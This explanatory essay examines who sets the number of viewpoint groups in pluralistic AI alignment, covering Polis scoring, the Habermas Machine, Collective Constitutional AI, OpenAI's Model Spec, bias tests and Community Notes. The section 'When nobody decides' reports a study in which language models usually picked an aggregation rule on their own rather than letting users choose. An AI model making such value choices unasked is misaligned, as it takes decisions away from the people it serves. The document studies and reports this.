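A common objection to listing groups that need representation is that the list has no natural end. Kymlicka observed that Young's list of oppressed groups in the United States seemed to cover about 80% of the population. Each group also contains smaller groups with their own experiences. For example, an average over all women or all Black people can hide the situation of Black women. Dividing people further would soon leave most surveys with too few people in each group for reliable results.

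Defenders can reply that the criteria exclude many groups, such as stamp collectors, who have no history of oppression, and that doubtful cases don't cancel the claims of clear ones. This is a good answer to the objection that any group could qualify. It is less useful for setting K, because it identifies the strongest claims without determining where to stop. Quotas and information criteria provide a stopping point, but only because someone has already chosen the number of places or the size of the penalty.

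Under these theories, group C's claim also depends on who its members are. If they are an Indigenous people and statements 9 and 10 concern their land, Kymlicka's argument gives them a claim to have their own viewpoint represented, even at 1% of the population. If they are a scattered tenth of residents with an unusual combination of views on parking, none of the four theorists gives them a special claim, and they would have to rely on their numbers.

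## How too many groups break up agreement

A separate group protects C's view, but each added group also has a drawback. Fragmentation is the loss of visible or usable agreement when a partition splits people who largely agree. A statement that most people accept may stop counting as common ground, like-minded people may gain influence because an analyst has divided them, or the groups may appear to differ in ways they don't.

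### When consensus requires every group

Many tools for finding common ground look for statements with high approval in every group. The simplest way to score a statement is by its lowest approval rate in any group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) explains that Remesh, a platform for large online discussions, scores statements this way. The organisers of a discussion usually name the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding project.

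Splitting a group can never raise this score. Suppose an analyst splits a group with approval rate p into two parts with rates p₁ and p₂, and the first part has a share s of the members. Then

p = s p₁ + (1 − s) p₂

When a group is split, its approval rate p is an average of its parts' rates, so at least one part approves at a rate of p or less. If the original group had the lowest rate, the new lowest rate is the same or lower. If another group had the lowest rate, that group remains, so the split cannot raise the minimum.

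Suppose the ten-statement survey had an eleventh statement, which 90% of A, 80% of B and 20% of C approve. Across the whole sample, 80% approve. If B and C are merged, the lowest approval rate in any group is their joint rate of (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2)/0.4, or 65%. If C is separate, the lowest rate is 20%. If common ground requires a majority in every group, the statement therefore qualifies with two groups but not with three. With one group per person, only unanimous statements would qualify.

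This argument applies only when new groups are formed by splitting existing ones. Hierarchical clustering always meets this condition as K, the number of groups, rises. K-means computes its groups from scratch for each K, so the groups at K = 3 may not be subdivisions of the groups at K = 2, and the lowest rate could rise.

### Group-informed consensus

Polis, the consultation tool that sorts participants into two to five groups, multiplies the groups' approval rates instead of taking the lowest. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines the score as

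Π_g (a_g + 1)/(v_g + 2)

where a_g is the number of "agree" votes in group g and v_g is the group's total number of votes on the statement. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted. The score is meant to counter the "tyranny of the majority", because a small group that is united against a statement can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously.

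The product of the groups' approval rates is more sensitive to the number of groups, K, than the lowest rate is. Splitting a group replaces one factor, p, with two, p₁ and p₂, so the score falls even if the two halves have the same opinion. If 80% of every group approves a statement, it scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, ignoring the 1 and 2 added to the counts.

Polis uses the score to compare statements within one conversation, so it wouldn't matter if every score fell by the same proportion. But the order can change too. Suppose 60% of each group approves a twelfth statement:

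| | Whole sample | Lowest rate, two groups | Lowest rate, three groups | Product, two groups | Product, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 11 | 80% | 65% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Statement 12 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 0.22 |

Statement 11 does better on both scores with two groups, and statement 12 does better with three. The choice of K matters more here than the choice of formula. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) also reports that the lowest rate closely tracked the product in Polis conversations with two main groups.

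In real votes, a candidate's ranking can depend heavily on how voters are divided into groups. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to a survey of 2,836 voters in the 2007 French presidential election, who could approve as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. François Bayrou, a centrist with support from across the political spectrum, won approval from 47% of voters, but the Polis method ranked him 11th. It ranked Arlette Laguiller first, although she had 43% approval and her support was more concentrated.

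They also rescored 371 statements from a real Polis conversation. They reproduced Polis's scores exactly when they used its groups, but when they clustered the same votes again, the score of at least one statement changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, so the final groups depend partly on earlier ones. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations. The result matched the reported number in 70 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in 9. Gelauff doesn't argue that the recalculated numbers are better, but they show that the same votes can produce different numbers of groups and therefore different lists of common ground.

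### Whether the lost agreement was real

A defender of the three-group partition can reasonably reply that the consensus on statement 11 was never real. The merged group's 65% approval was an average of 80% and 20%, and it looked like agreement only because the merger hid C. If people on either side of a split disagree about a statement, the split reveals their disagreement rather than causing fragmentation. The Computational Democracy Project discusses "the danger of engineering false consensus" in its guidance on Polis.

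A statement with 80% support may still belong on the list. The lowest-rate rule effectively gives C a veto, and would do the same for a group with 1% of the population. That may be appropriate in peace talks, where either side can walk away, but it is much harder to defend in a summary of residents' views on parking. A report could instead show that 80% of people approve the statement and that most of a group that makes up a tenth of the population reject it.

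The number of groups is a poor guide to how divided people are. *Mathematical measures of societal polarisation* (2022) describes a population with several clusters, one of which contains 85% of the people. Counting clusters would make this population look divided when it is close to consensus. Gelauff notes that press coverage and research on Polis conversations often lead with the number of groups.

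Blair and colleagues propose scores that don't rely on a single way of dividing people into groups. To score a statement, one version goes through every other statement, divides people into those who approve it and those who don't, and records the lower of the two groups' approval rates for the statement being scored. The score is the average of these rates. This method ranked Bayrou first, and its rankings changed less than those of the Polis method when the researchers hid most of the votes.

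In the ten-statement survey, statement 11 still scores higher on this measure, at about 0.71 against 0.60 for statement 12. But C's opposition barely affects the result. When people are divided by their answers to statement 9 or 10, 80% of each side approves statement 11. Dividing people by one statement at a time preserves the agreement between A and B, but it hides C's opposition much as a two-group partition does.

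### Influence gained by splitting

When every group has equal weight, splitting a group also shifts influence. Giving C its own group cuts A's influence from one half to one third, although A still makes up 60% of the sample. If m of the K groups share a view, that view has m/K of the influence, however many people hold it. An organised campaign could exploit this by having its supporters vote differently on side issues, so that the software sorts them into two groups.

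Voting theorists study a similar problem with candidates. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed that a voting rule should be independent of clones, which are candidates that every voter ranks next to one another. Adding a clone should not change which candidate wins, except that one clone may replace another. Plurality voting fails this test because clones split their supporters' votes.

The Borda rule has the opposite problem, because adding a clone of an answer can help that answer win. Suppose 60 people prefer answer x to answer y and 40 prefer y to x, so x wins. Then y′ is added, a slightly worse copy of y that everyone ranks just below it. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, x gets 60 × 2 = 120 points and y gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140. Y now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

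This matters for AI training because the standard reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda rule. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts Tideman's condition to reward models and makes it stricter, so that adding a copy of an existing answer should change neither the winner nor any answer's reward.

A similar test is useful for groups, although the comparison isn't exact because groups are sets of voters rather than candidates. The test is to split a group into two halves with identical opinions and see whether the result changes. The table shows the outcome for five ways of combining the groups' approval rates, along with the score each gives statement 11.

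| Rule | Two groups | Three groups | Effect of splitting a group into identical halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by group size | 0.80 | 0.80 | None |
| Geometric mean, weighted by group size | 0.79 | 0.75 | None |
| Lowest group | 0.65 | 0.20 | None |
| Average, equal weights | 0.78 | 0.63 | Can rise or fall |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.14 | Falls unless the group is unanimous |

Weighting by size passes the test because the weights of the two halves add up to the weight of the original group. A compromise between size and equality doesn't pass. For example, weighting each group by the square root of its size gives A 55% of the influence with two groups but 47% with three.

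The geometric mean raises each group's rate to the power of that group's share, then multiplies the results. It belongs to a family of scores that Blair and colleagues study for two groups. It seems a good compromise for ranking statements, because C's opposition lowers a statement's score without amounting to a veto.

Weighting by size leaves C with only a tenth of the influence, which will disappoint anyone who chose equal weights to protect minorities. Wu and Bodhwani accept that protecting minorities and matching the population may require different weights. A developer could reserve a fixed share for C, say 20%, and divide the rest among the other groups by size. Splitting A or B would then change neither C's share nor the balance between A and B. The developer would have to justify the 20% openly, whereas with equal weights C's share depends on how many other groups the analyst finds.

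### Differences that nobody holds

Dividing people into many small groups can also create apparent differences by chance. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people about a proposal and sorts them by two genders, four age bands and five religions. This gives 40 groups averaging 25 people each. Even if true support were exactly 50% in every group, the most favourable group in the sample would typically show about 72% support and the least favourable about 28%. A developer who trained a steerable model on these figures would teach it a large difference in opinion that doesn't exist.

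The problem is worse with about three people per group, as on some OvertonBench questions. Suppose 60 people each have an 80% chance of approving a statement. If an analyst divides them at random into 20 groups of three, there is an 89% chance that most members of at least one group will reject it. With two groups of 30, this would almost never happen. Small groups are also hard to train on, as Wang and colleagues found with 50 groups of film viewers.

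Language models used to identify viewpoints may also count the same opinion twice. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSPECTRA*, using 762 opinions on 100 topics from the debate site Kialo. They had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. They then joined several of these arguments into one passage and asked 12 models how many distinct opinions it contained. One passage had eight arguments but only four opinions. Half of the arguments were variations on the claim that schools harm students' mental health by enforcing conformity.

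The best model gave the exact number for 36.2% of the 500 passages, compared with 44.0% for people. All 12 models failed on the same 47 passages. Of their 564 wrong answers on those passages, 71.5% were too high, 24.6% were too low, and the rest were invalid. Nie and colleagues suggest that models mistake differences in wording for differences in opinion.

The breakdown of errors covers only the hardest passages, so it doesn't show how often models overcount in general. The models tested are also much weaker than the best ones available now. The correct number is debatable too, since people failed to match it more than half the time. Their answers were off by 1.01 on average, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini's 0.94. The answer key follows Kialo's division of its debates, which lists "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts" and "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" as separate opinions.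 Another editor might reasonably have merged them.

Overcounting would distort evaluations that use a model to list viewpoints. If a list of six contained three distinct viewpoints and a paraphrase of each, an answer that covered two of the distinct ones might score 2/6 instead of 2/3. A model that produced all six would look more pluralistic than one that stated each distinct viewpoint once.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend removing duplicates and reporting validity alongside coverage. Validity is the share of the viewpoints in an answer that people actually hold. An answer with all three real viewpoints and three invented ones would score 3/3 for coverage but 3/6 for validity.

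### Partial pooling

One remedy for noisy estimates is partial pooling, which moves each group's result towards the overall average and moves small groups furthest. A simple version is

estimate = (n × group rate + m × overall rate)/(n + m)

where n is the number of people in the group and m is how many people's worth of evidence the overall rate counts for. The analyst can estimate m from the data by comparing the variation within groups with the variation between them. If groups differ little, m is large.

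If m is 10 and the overall approval rate is 80%, a group of three people who all reject a statement would have an estimated approval rate of 62% instead of zero. A group of 300 who all reject it would have an estimate of about 3%. Surprising results therefore count for less when they come from only a few people.

Partial pooling can also weaken a real minority view. Suppose a sample includes ten members of C, and two of them approve statement 11. Pooling raises C's estimated approval from 20% to 50%, which makes a group that mostly opposes the statement look evenly split. But if C's members shared the overall approval rate of 80%, the chance of two or fewer approving would be only about 1 in 13,000. If the sample had 100 members of C with the same 20% approval, pooling would raise the estimate only to 25%.

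Part of the problem is the assumption that C resembles everyone else. Wu and Bodhwani say that developers should make such assumptions explicit.

### Testing where groups agree

Wu and Bodhwani also recommend testing models on questions that different groups answer similarly. They warn that a group label in a prompt can trigger an exaggerated association, so a model may change its answer when asked to represent a group whose members agree with everyone else. A steerable model with separate perspectives for B and C should give nearly the same answers for both on statements 1–8. If it regularly answers "no" for B and "yes" for C, it is showing a difference that doesn't exist between the groups.

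A developer should also test statements 9 and 10, because a model that ignored group labels would pass the test on the first eight statements but give C's members B's answers on the last two. Ideally, the developer would use one set of respondents to choose the test questions and another to score the model, because small groups can appear to agree or disagree by chance.

These tests could help choose K. If separate estimates for B and C predict new answers better on statements 9 and 10, and no worse on statements 1–8, that is a good reason to separate the groups. If splitting them adds differences on statements 1–8 that don't appear among new respondents, the developer should pool those answers or keep the groups together.

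### Seeking one shared statement

Some systems avoid the problem by looking for a single statement that people can share. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
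2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings, and the system shows the participants the leading drafts to rank for themselves.
5. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to produce revised statements for another vote.

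The system works with individual rankings, so nobody has to divide participants into groups. The Schulze method is also independent of clones, which is useful when a language model may write several versions of the same draft.

The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), reports that its 5,734 participants preferred the AI system's statements to those of human mediators. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, they did so in 56% of cases, a modest margin. Discussion through the system also reduced disagreement within groups, unlike discussion without a mediator.

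The evidence on minorities is more mixed. According to the Harvard summary, the machine's statements and the human ones did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's position. Tessler and colleagues report that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their size, and that the revised statements gave the minority more weight than its size alone would. This suggests that a chance to object can protect a minority even when the system has no separate group for it.

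A shared statement is still a poor substitute for an Overton-pluralistic answer, since it omits whatever people can't agree on. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus. A system that rewards agreement could lead people to stop exploring a disagreement they needed to understand.

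The experiments also used groups of no more than five people. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking approval from a much larger group might produce short, bland statements. But statements with broad support can be specific. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* suggests that support across groups may depend more on finding concrete solutions than on wording that each side can read differently.

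For larger populations, Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would find a shared statement at each table. It would combine these statements ten at a time, then combine the ten results.

The outcome again depends on how people are divided. If residents were assigned to tables at random, C would have an average of one member per table. That person's objection might survive the critique stage, but if it didn't, it wouldn't reach any later stage. If like-minded people sat together, C would fill about ten tables and its position would reach the next stage, but somebody would first have to decide which residents were like-minded.

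## Who sets the number in systems used today

For most commercial language models, it is hard to find out who chose the number of viewpoints, or whether anybody did. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) used ten questions to examine three years of public documents on six families of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. It was often unclear who had decided what the models should aim for, and developers seemed to make these choices on their company's behalf with little or no discussion. The companies also gave few details about how they select annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might influence the data. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a reward model averages over people who disagree. In most cases, the number of viewpoints in training is probably one, because that is the default in the standard method.

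A few organisations have published enough to trace the number to its source.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public to write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they replaced Anthropic's list with a public one:

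1. They recruited 1,002 American adults, a sample meant to match the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, and couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company didn't track it.
2. Participants voted on one another's statements in Polis and could add their own after 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements, which left 275.
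3. Polis's standard method divided the participants into two opinion groups.
4. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' approval rates, and took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas.
5. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a model on the result.

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. That takes 85% approval in both groups, or roughly 95% in one and 77% in the other. With three groups, the order of the statements could have changed, as it does for statements 11 and 12 in the ten-statement survey, and a principle that a small set of people strongly rejected might not have been included.

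Two is also the smallest number of groups that Polis can return, so finding two groups is weak evidence that Americans had two distinct views about chatbots. Other results suggest they mostly agreed. For the median statement, the share of votes to agree and the share to disagree differed by 75 percentage points. If the participants were one group with scattered dissenters, the two-group rule gave some dissenters more influence than a simple count of votes would have, depending on where the software divided the participants.

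The figure of 95 came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Huang and colleagues counted the ideas in it and matched that number in the new constitution, partly because a list of similar length was less likely to cause problems in training and partly to make the two models comparable. They acknowledge that there was no "true" reference point. Both reasons are sensible for an experiment, but they let the number of ideas in the developer's own document determine how far down the public's list the new constitution would go.

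Participants knew that their votes would shape the rules for a chatbot, but they had no say in the number of groups or ideas. Huang and colleagues published the votes and the code, so anyone can repeat the calculation with three groups.

Choosing principles that both groups accept also did not make the model represent either group better. On a test that compares a model's answers with American opinion polls, the publicly trained model scored two to three percentage points lower than the standard one for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, in line with the public's preference for impartiality. Participants may have wanted this, but it means that the number of groups consulted about a model's principles can be quite different from the number of viewpoints in its answers.

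The publicly trained model was an experiment. Anthropic later added one of its principles, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, to review between five and 20 prompts each on sensitive subjects. For every prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking. A language model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

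The researchers chose both numbers in this design. One is the number of answers per prompt, which they set at four. They generated three to cover different realistic opinions about how best to respond, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth. A participant whose preferred response was not among the four could say so in writing but couldn't rank it.

The other number is one, because the project updated "a single set of defaults". OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research, which might define several sets of defaults for people with different values. OpenAI is open about choosing K = 1 and acknowledges its limits, citing cultural divides "where no single default will satisfy everyone".

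The average agreement with the Spec's ranking would be 80% even if a tenth of participants agreed with it only 35% of the time, as long as the rest agreed 85% of the time. OpenAI released the data, so other researchers could look for such a group.

OpenAI, not the participants, decided what went into the Spec. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the participants' rankings into proposals, which OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed against safety policy, product plans and risks the survey couldn't capture, such as mass political manipulation. The reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI notes that it did not check the final proposals with the participants, and that changes to the Spec's higher-ranking rules were less likely to pass.

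### The Model Spec

In the version of the Spec dated October 2025, OpenAI (2025) also told the model to describe "significant views" on topics with several perspectives, give the strongest arguments for each, and divide its attention according to how widely people accept each view and how good the evidence is. OpenAI did not specify a number of views or define "significant". The model had to decide how many to include as it wrote each answer, so K could vary from one reply to the next without anyone recording it.

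The instructions also depended on the kind of question. For a factual question, the model was to favour the position with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question such as euthanasia, it was to give context and varying cultural perspectives without taking a stance. If someone asked whether slavery should be legal, it was to answer that slavery is wrong. Classifying the question therefore comes before deciding how many views to include, and can reduce the number to one.

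The rule allowed a third view, but the worked examples on higher taxes for the wealthy, affirmative action, and whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder each set out two sides. A model that learned from these examples would have learned to give two. A related rule required the model to present perspectives from any point of "an opinion spectrum" on request, which also suggests a single line with two ends. Group C's combination of views has no obvious place on such a line.

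Users could change the default by asking for a particular perspective, and so could developers who build products on OpenAI's models. In one example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks its opinion gets only that side. OpenAI conceded that the user might not know the developer had changed the default. It ruled out such outside changes where they would bias answers in ChatGPT itself, but other companies' products could present only one view without the reader being able to tell.

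In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five underlying values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. An instruction to be objective leaves the number of perspectives to the model's judgment even more than the 2025 wording about significant views did.

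According to OpenAI's account, as summarised in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can alter.

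OpenAI has invited the public to say where they disagree with the new balance. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents this kind of feedback, including the 2025 survey, as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped. So far, people can object to a default, but OpenAI decides whether to change it.

### Tests of political even-handedness

Anthropic published a test of political bias in November 2025. It gives a model two prompts on the same contested topic, one from the left and one from the right, such as requests to argue for the Democratic and the Republican approach to healthcare. Another model compares the two answers for depth, quality of evidence and willingness to help. The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task.

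The test design therefore fixes the number of sides at two. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. These scores measure only whether a model treated the two sides alike, so a model could reach 100% while handling all other positions badly. If the prompts represented only the views of A and B, the results wouldn't show how the model responds to a member of C.

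A separate measure records how often an answer acknowledges opposing perspectives, which Opus 4.1 did 46% of the time. This is closer to a test of Overton pluralism, but an answer can pass by mentioning a single counterargument.

Using only two sides keeps the test manageable. Comparing every pair among K viewpoints takes K(K − 1)/2 comparisons per task, which is 1 for two viewpoints, 3 for three and 36 for Pew's nine types. With nine types, Anthropic's 1,350 pairs would become 48,600. A tester could reduce this number by comparing each viewpoint with a neutral request instead of with every other viewpoint. Anthropic released the prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can add a third side. It also acknowledged that the test concentrates on American politics.

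Other companies make a similar assumption. In its October 2025 bias test, OpenAI worded questions on 100 topics in five ways, along a single scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it wanted the model to be able to articulate "both sides of a contentious issue".

Two may well be the right number of sides for a question about whether to pass a particular bill. It fits worse when people combine positions across issues. Three of Pew's groups, for example, want secure borders but mostly don't support a deportation effort. These tests apply one format to every topic, so they can't distinguish between the two cases.

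### Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets volunteers attach corrections or context to posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system represents differences of viewpoint by placing every rater on a scale that it learns from the ratings, rather than by sorting raters into groups.

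The main model predicts rater u's rating of note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

where μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the rater tends to be, f_u is the rater's position on the scale and f_n is the note's slant. The remaining term, i_n, is the helpfulness that slant can't explain, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

Suppose, ignoring μ and i_u, that 80% of raters sit at +1 on the scale and 20% at −1. Everyone at +1 finds a note helpful, but only 20% of those at −1 do, so its overall approval is 84%. The model has to satisfy i_n + f_n = 1 and i_n − f_n = 0.2, which gives i_n = 0.6. Another note that 80% of each group finds helpful has a lower overall approval, 80%, but ranks higher because its i_n is 0.8.

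The main model in the scoring code X had published by 2025 used one dimension. In the United States, that dimension mostly separates left from right. X also ran separate versions for some groups of contributors and some topics, which helps when a local disagreement doesn't follow the general pattern.

The number of dimensions here, like the number of groups elsewhere, determines which divisions a note has to bridge. Suppose that all homeowners but only 30% of renters find a third note helpful, and that homeowners are 80% of raters at both ends of the political scale. With one dimension, approval is 86% at each end, so the note gets an i_n of 0.86 and ranks above the note with 0.8. If the model had a second dimension that separated homeowners from renters, it would treat the renters' objection as a difference of viewpoint. The third note's i_n would then fall to 0.65, the midpoint between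 100% and 30%, and it would rank below the note with 0.8.

X publishes the code and the ratings, so anyone with the skills can rerun the scoring with two dimensions and see which notes would appear or disappear. Few systems of this size are so easy to inspect. But only X can change the version that runs on the platform, and the volunteers whose ratings place them on the scale have no vote on how many scales to use. The setting also spreads to other services. When Meta introduced its own community notes in 2025, it said it would start from X's algorithm.

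### Government rules

In the United States, a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to update their procurement policies by March 2026 and to put these requirements into their contracts. The order covers federal purchases, not the chatbot versions the public uses, and a later president could revoke it.

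The order doesn't specify how many perspectives a neutral answer contains. A vendor could claim compliance for a model that gives two sides, five sides or only undisputed facts. The order lets vendors show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. The most convenient evidence is likely to be a test the vendor already runs, and the published tests are designed for two sides. The order could therefore end up enforcing the number that companies chose for their own tests.

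China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". On questions where those values require a particular answer, a compliant model can present only that viewpoint.

In Britain, the regulator Ofcom requires broadcasters covering major political controversies to include an appropriately wide range of significant views and give them due weight. These rules don't apply to chatbots, but OpenAI's 2025 wording was very similar. Neither gives a number, but a viewer who thinks a programme left out a significant view can complain to a public body independent of the broadcaster.

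### Comparing the cases

| System | Number | Where it came from | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Two opinion groups | Default method in Polis | Recalculate from public data |
| OpenAI's 2025 survey | One set of defaults | Researchers' setting | Reanalyse public data |
| Model Spec, 2025 version | None stated, two sides in the main examples | Two-sided assumption | Ask for other perspectives |
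| Anthropic's even-handedness test | Two sides | Two-sided assumption | Add a side and rerun it |
| OpenAI's bias test | One scale from left to right | Two-sided assumption | Criticise the design |
| Community Notes | One dimension in the main model | Company's setting | Rerun the public code |
| US federal order | None | Left to vendors and agencies | Lobby or vote |

Among the six systems that have or imply a number, the number came from a software default in one, a setting that researchers or engineers chose in two, and the assumption that politics has two sides in three. The public didn't decide the number in any of them. Collective Constitutional AI came closest to a public decision because participants wrote and voted on the principles, but the software and the researchers determined the groups and the cut-off. An elected president issued the federal order, which calls for models to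 be neutral but doesn't specify how many views neutrality requires.

A default or an engineer's setting is easier to dispute than the two-sided assumption. It is a definite value, so a critic with the data can show what another value would have produced. The two-sided assumption is built into the test's questions. Members of C can't use the results to show that the test left them out, because it never collected any answers about them.

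Most of the organisations published their number, or enough to work it out, but the people affected still had little power over it. A ChatGPT user can ask for five perspectives instead of two and will usually get them, but this changes only that user's answer, not the reward model, the developer's pre-release test, or what other users see by default.

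## Who should set the number

Choosing the number of viewpoints involves both technical and political questions. A statistician can judge better than most people whether a survey contains enough evidence to treat group C separately, but has no special authority on whether a tenth of the population should have a guaranteed place in an AI answer. If we can separate the two kinds of question, experts could answer the technical ones and a more representative body the political ones.

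### Technical and political questions

For the ten-statement survey, the division would look roughly like this:

| Question | Kind |
|---|---|
| Do separate estimates for B and C predict new answers better than a joint one? | Technical |
| Would group C reappear in a fresh sample? | Technical |
| How far might the estimate of C's view be from the truth? | Technical |
| How small a minority should have a guaranteed place? | Political |
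| How much disagreement should an answer show? | Political |
| Should groups count equally or by size? | Political |

Wu and Bodhwani recommend that before anyone adopts finer groups, researchers report how many people each group contains, compare coarse and fine estimates on the same questions, and test whether groups inferred by an algorithm are stable under resampling. These checks help answer the first three questions in the table, but they can't settle how small a minority can be and still deserve a guarantee.

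In practice, political choices also affect what the evidence can show. A pollster needs about 96 members of C to estimate the group's support for a proposal to within ten percentage points. Finding that many takes a general sample of about 960 people, or about 9,600 for a minority of 1%. A developer may be right that there is too little data to represent a group separately, but the amount of data depends on how much somebody decided to spend on the survey.

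Standards of evidence involve values too. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the evidence we should demand for a claim depends on how bad it would be to get it wrong. With 400 respondents, AIC would separate group C, which makes sense if missing a group is worse than inventing one. BIC would merge C into B, which makes sense if inventing a group is worse. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can avoid such judgments by reporting how probable a claim is and letting others decide how to act on it.

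Jeffrey's reply suggests a workable arrangement in which analysts publish the evidence for each number of groups and another body decides how much evidence a new group needs, preferably before seeing the results. The separation would be incomplete, because the analysts would still choose the survey questions and the statistical model. But a developer who uses BIC to justify two groups is also making a political choice about whether it is worse to represent too many groups or too few.

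*Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which is about selecting arguments for citizens to discuss, defends making the political commitment before considering efficiency. It points out that nobody justifies the secret ballot as the most accurate measure of preferences. People commit to secrecy first, then compare the efficiency of methods that preserve it. A community could similarly decide to include any view held by at least a tenth of its members, then ask researchers how much longer this makes the model's answers and whether people still read them.

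### When nobody decides

If nobody takes responsibility for the political questions, the model may settle them by default. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested this with three language models and pairs of people who had rated the same five options. In 1,200 cases, two common rules recommended different options. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and the other picks the option whose lower rating is highest. The first would pick a restaurant rated 10 and 3 over one rated 6 and 6, and the second would do the opposite.

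| Who chooses the rule, according to the prompt | How often the models recommended one option without asking |
|---|---|
| Nobody named | 93–98% |
| The users | Once in 3,600 responses |
| The model | 100% |

When users kept the choice, the models almost always explained what each approach would recommend and asked which to use. The three models favoured different outcomes when they made the choice themselves, although all of them could apply either rule perfectly on request. Combining two people's ratings is much simpler than dividing a population into groups, but the results suggest that a model won't usually point out that there is a choice to make.

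In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 91 invented prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between legitimate parties or missing information. They found that only 13.7% of 364 answers handled the difficulty fully. They recommend that systems refer unresolved cases to an accountable body, but someone would have to choose that body.

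### Developers

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that developers, users, regulators and other affected people often want different things from the same system, so the question is whether it is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Each of these parties has some claim to set the number of viewpoints.

Developers have the clearest practical claim to setting the number. They hold the data, can train a model with three groups instead of two, and can see what goes wrong. They are easy to identify, so critics, customers and courts know whom to hold responsible if a chatbot misrepresents a minority.

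But developers benefit from some numbers more than others. Each extra reward model costs money, each extra position makes an answer longer, and a company that designs its own test can choose a number of viewpoints that its model handles well. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) argues that control over alignment lets already powerful institutions spread their own worldview. It cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that developers play an "outsized role" in choosing their models' principles.

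A developer could reply that companies also prepare their own accounts, and that disclosure and outside audits control this conflict of interest. This works for technical questions, because an auditor can rerun the analysis and find mistakes. It is less convincing for political questions, such as whether to drop every group below 15%, because an auditor can check that the company applied the cutoff but not whether 15% was the right choice.

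### Users

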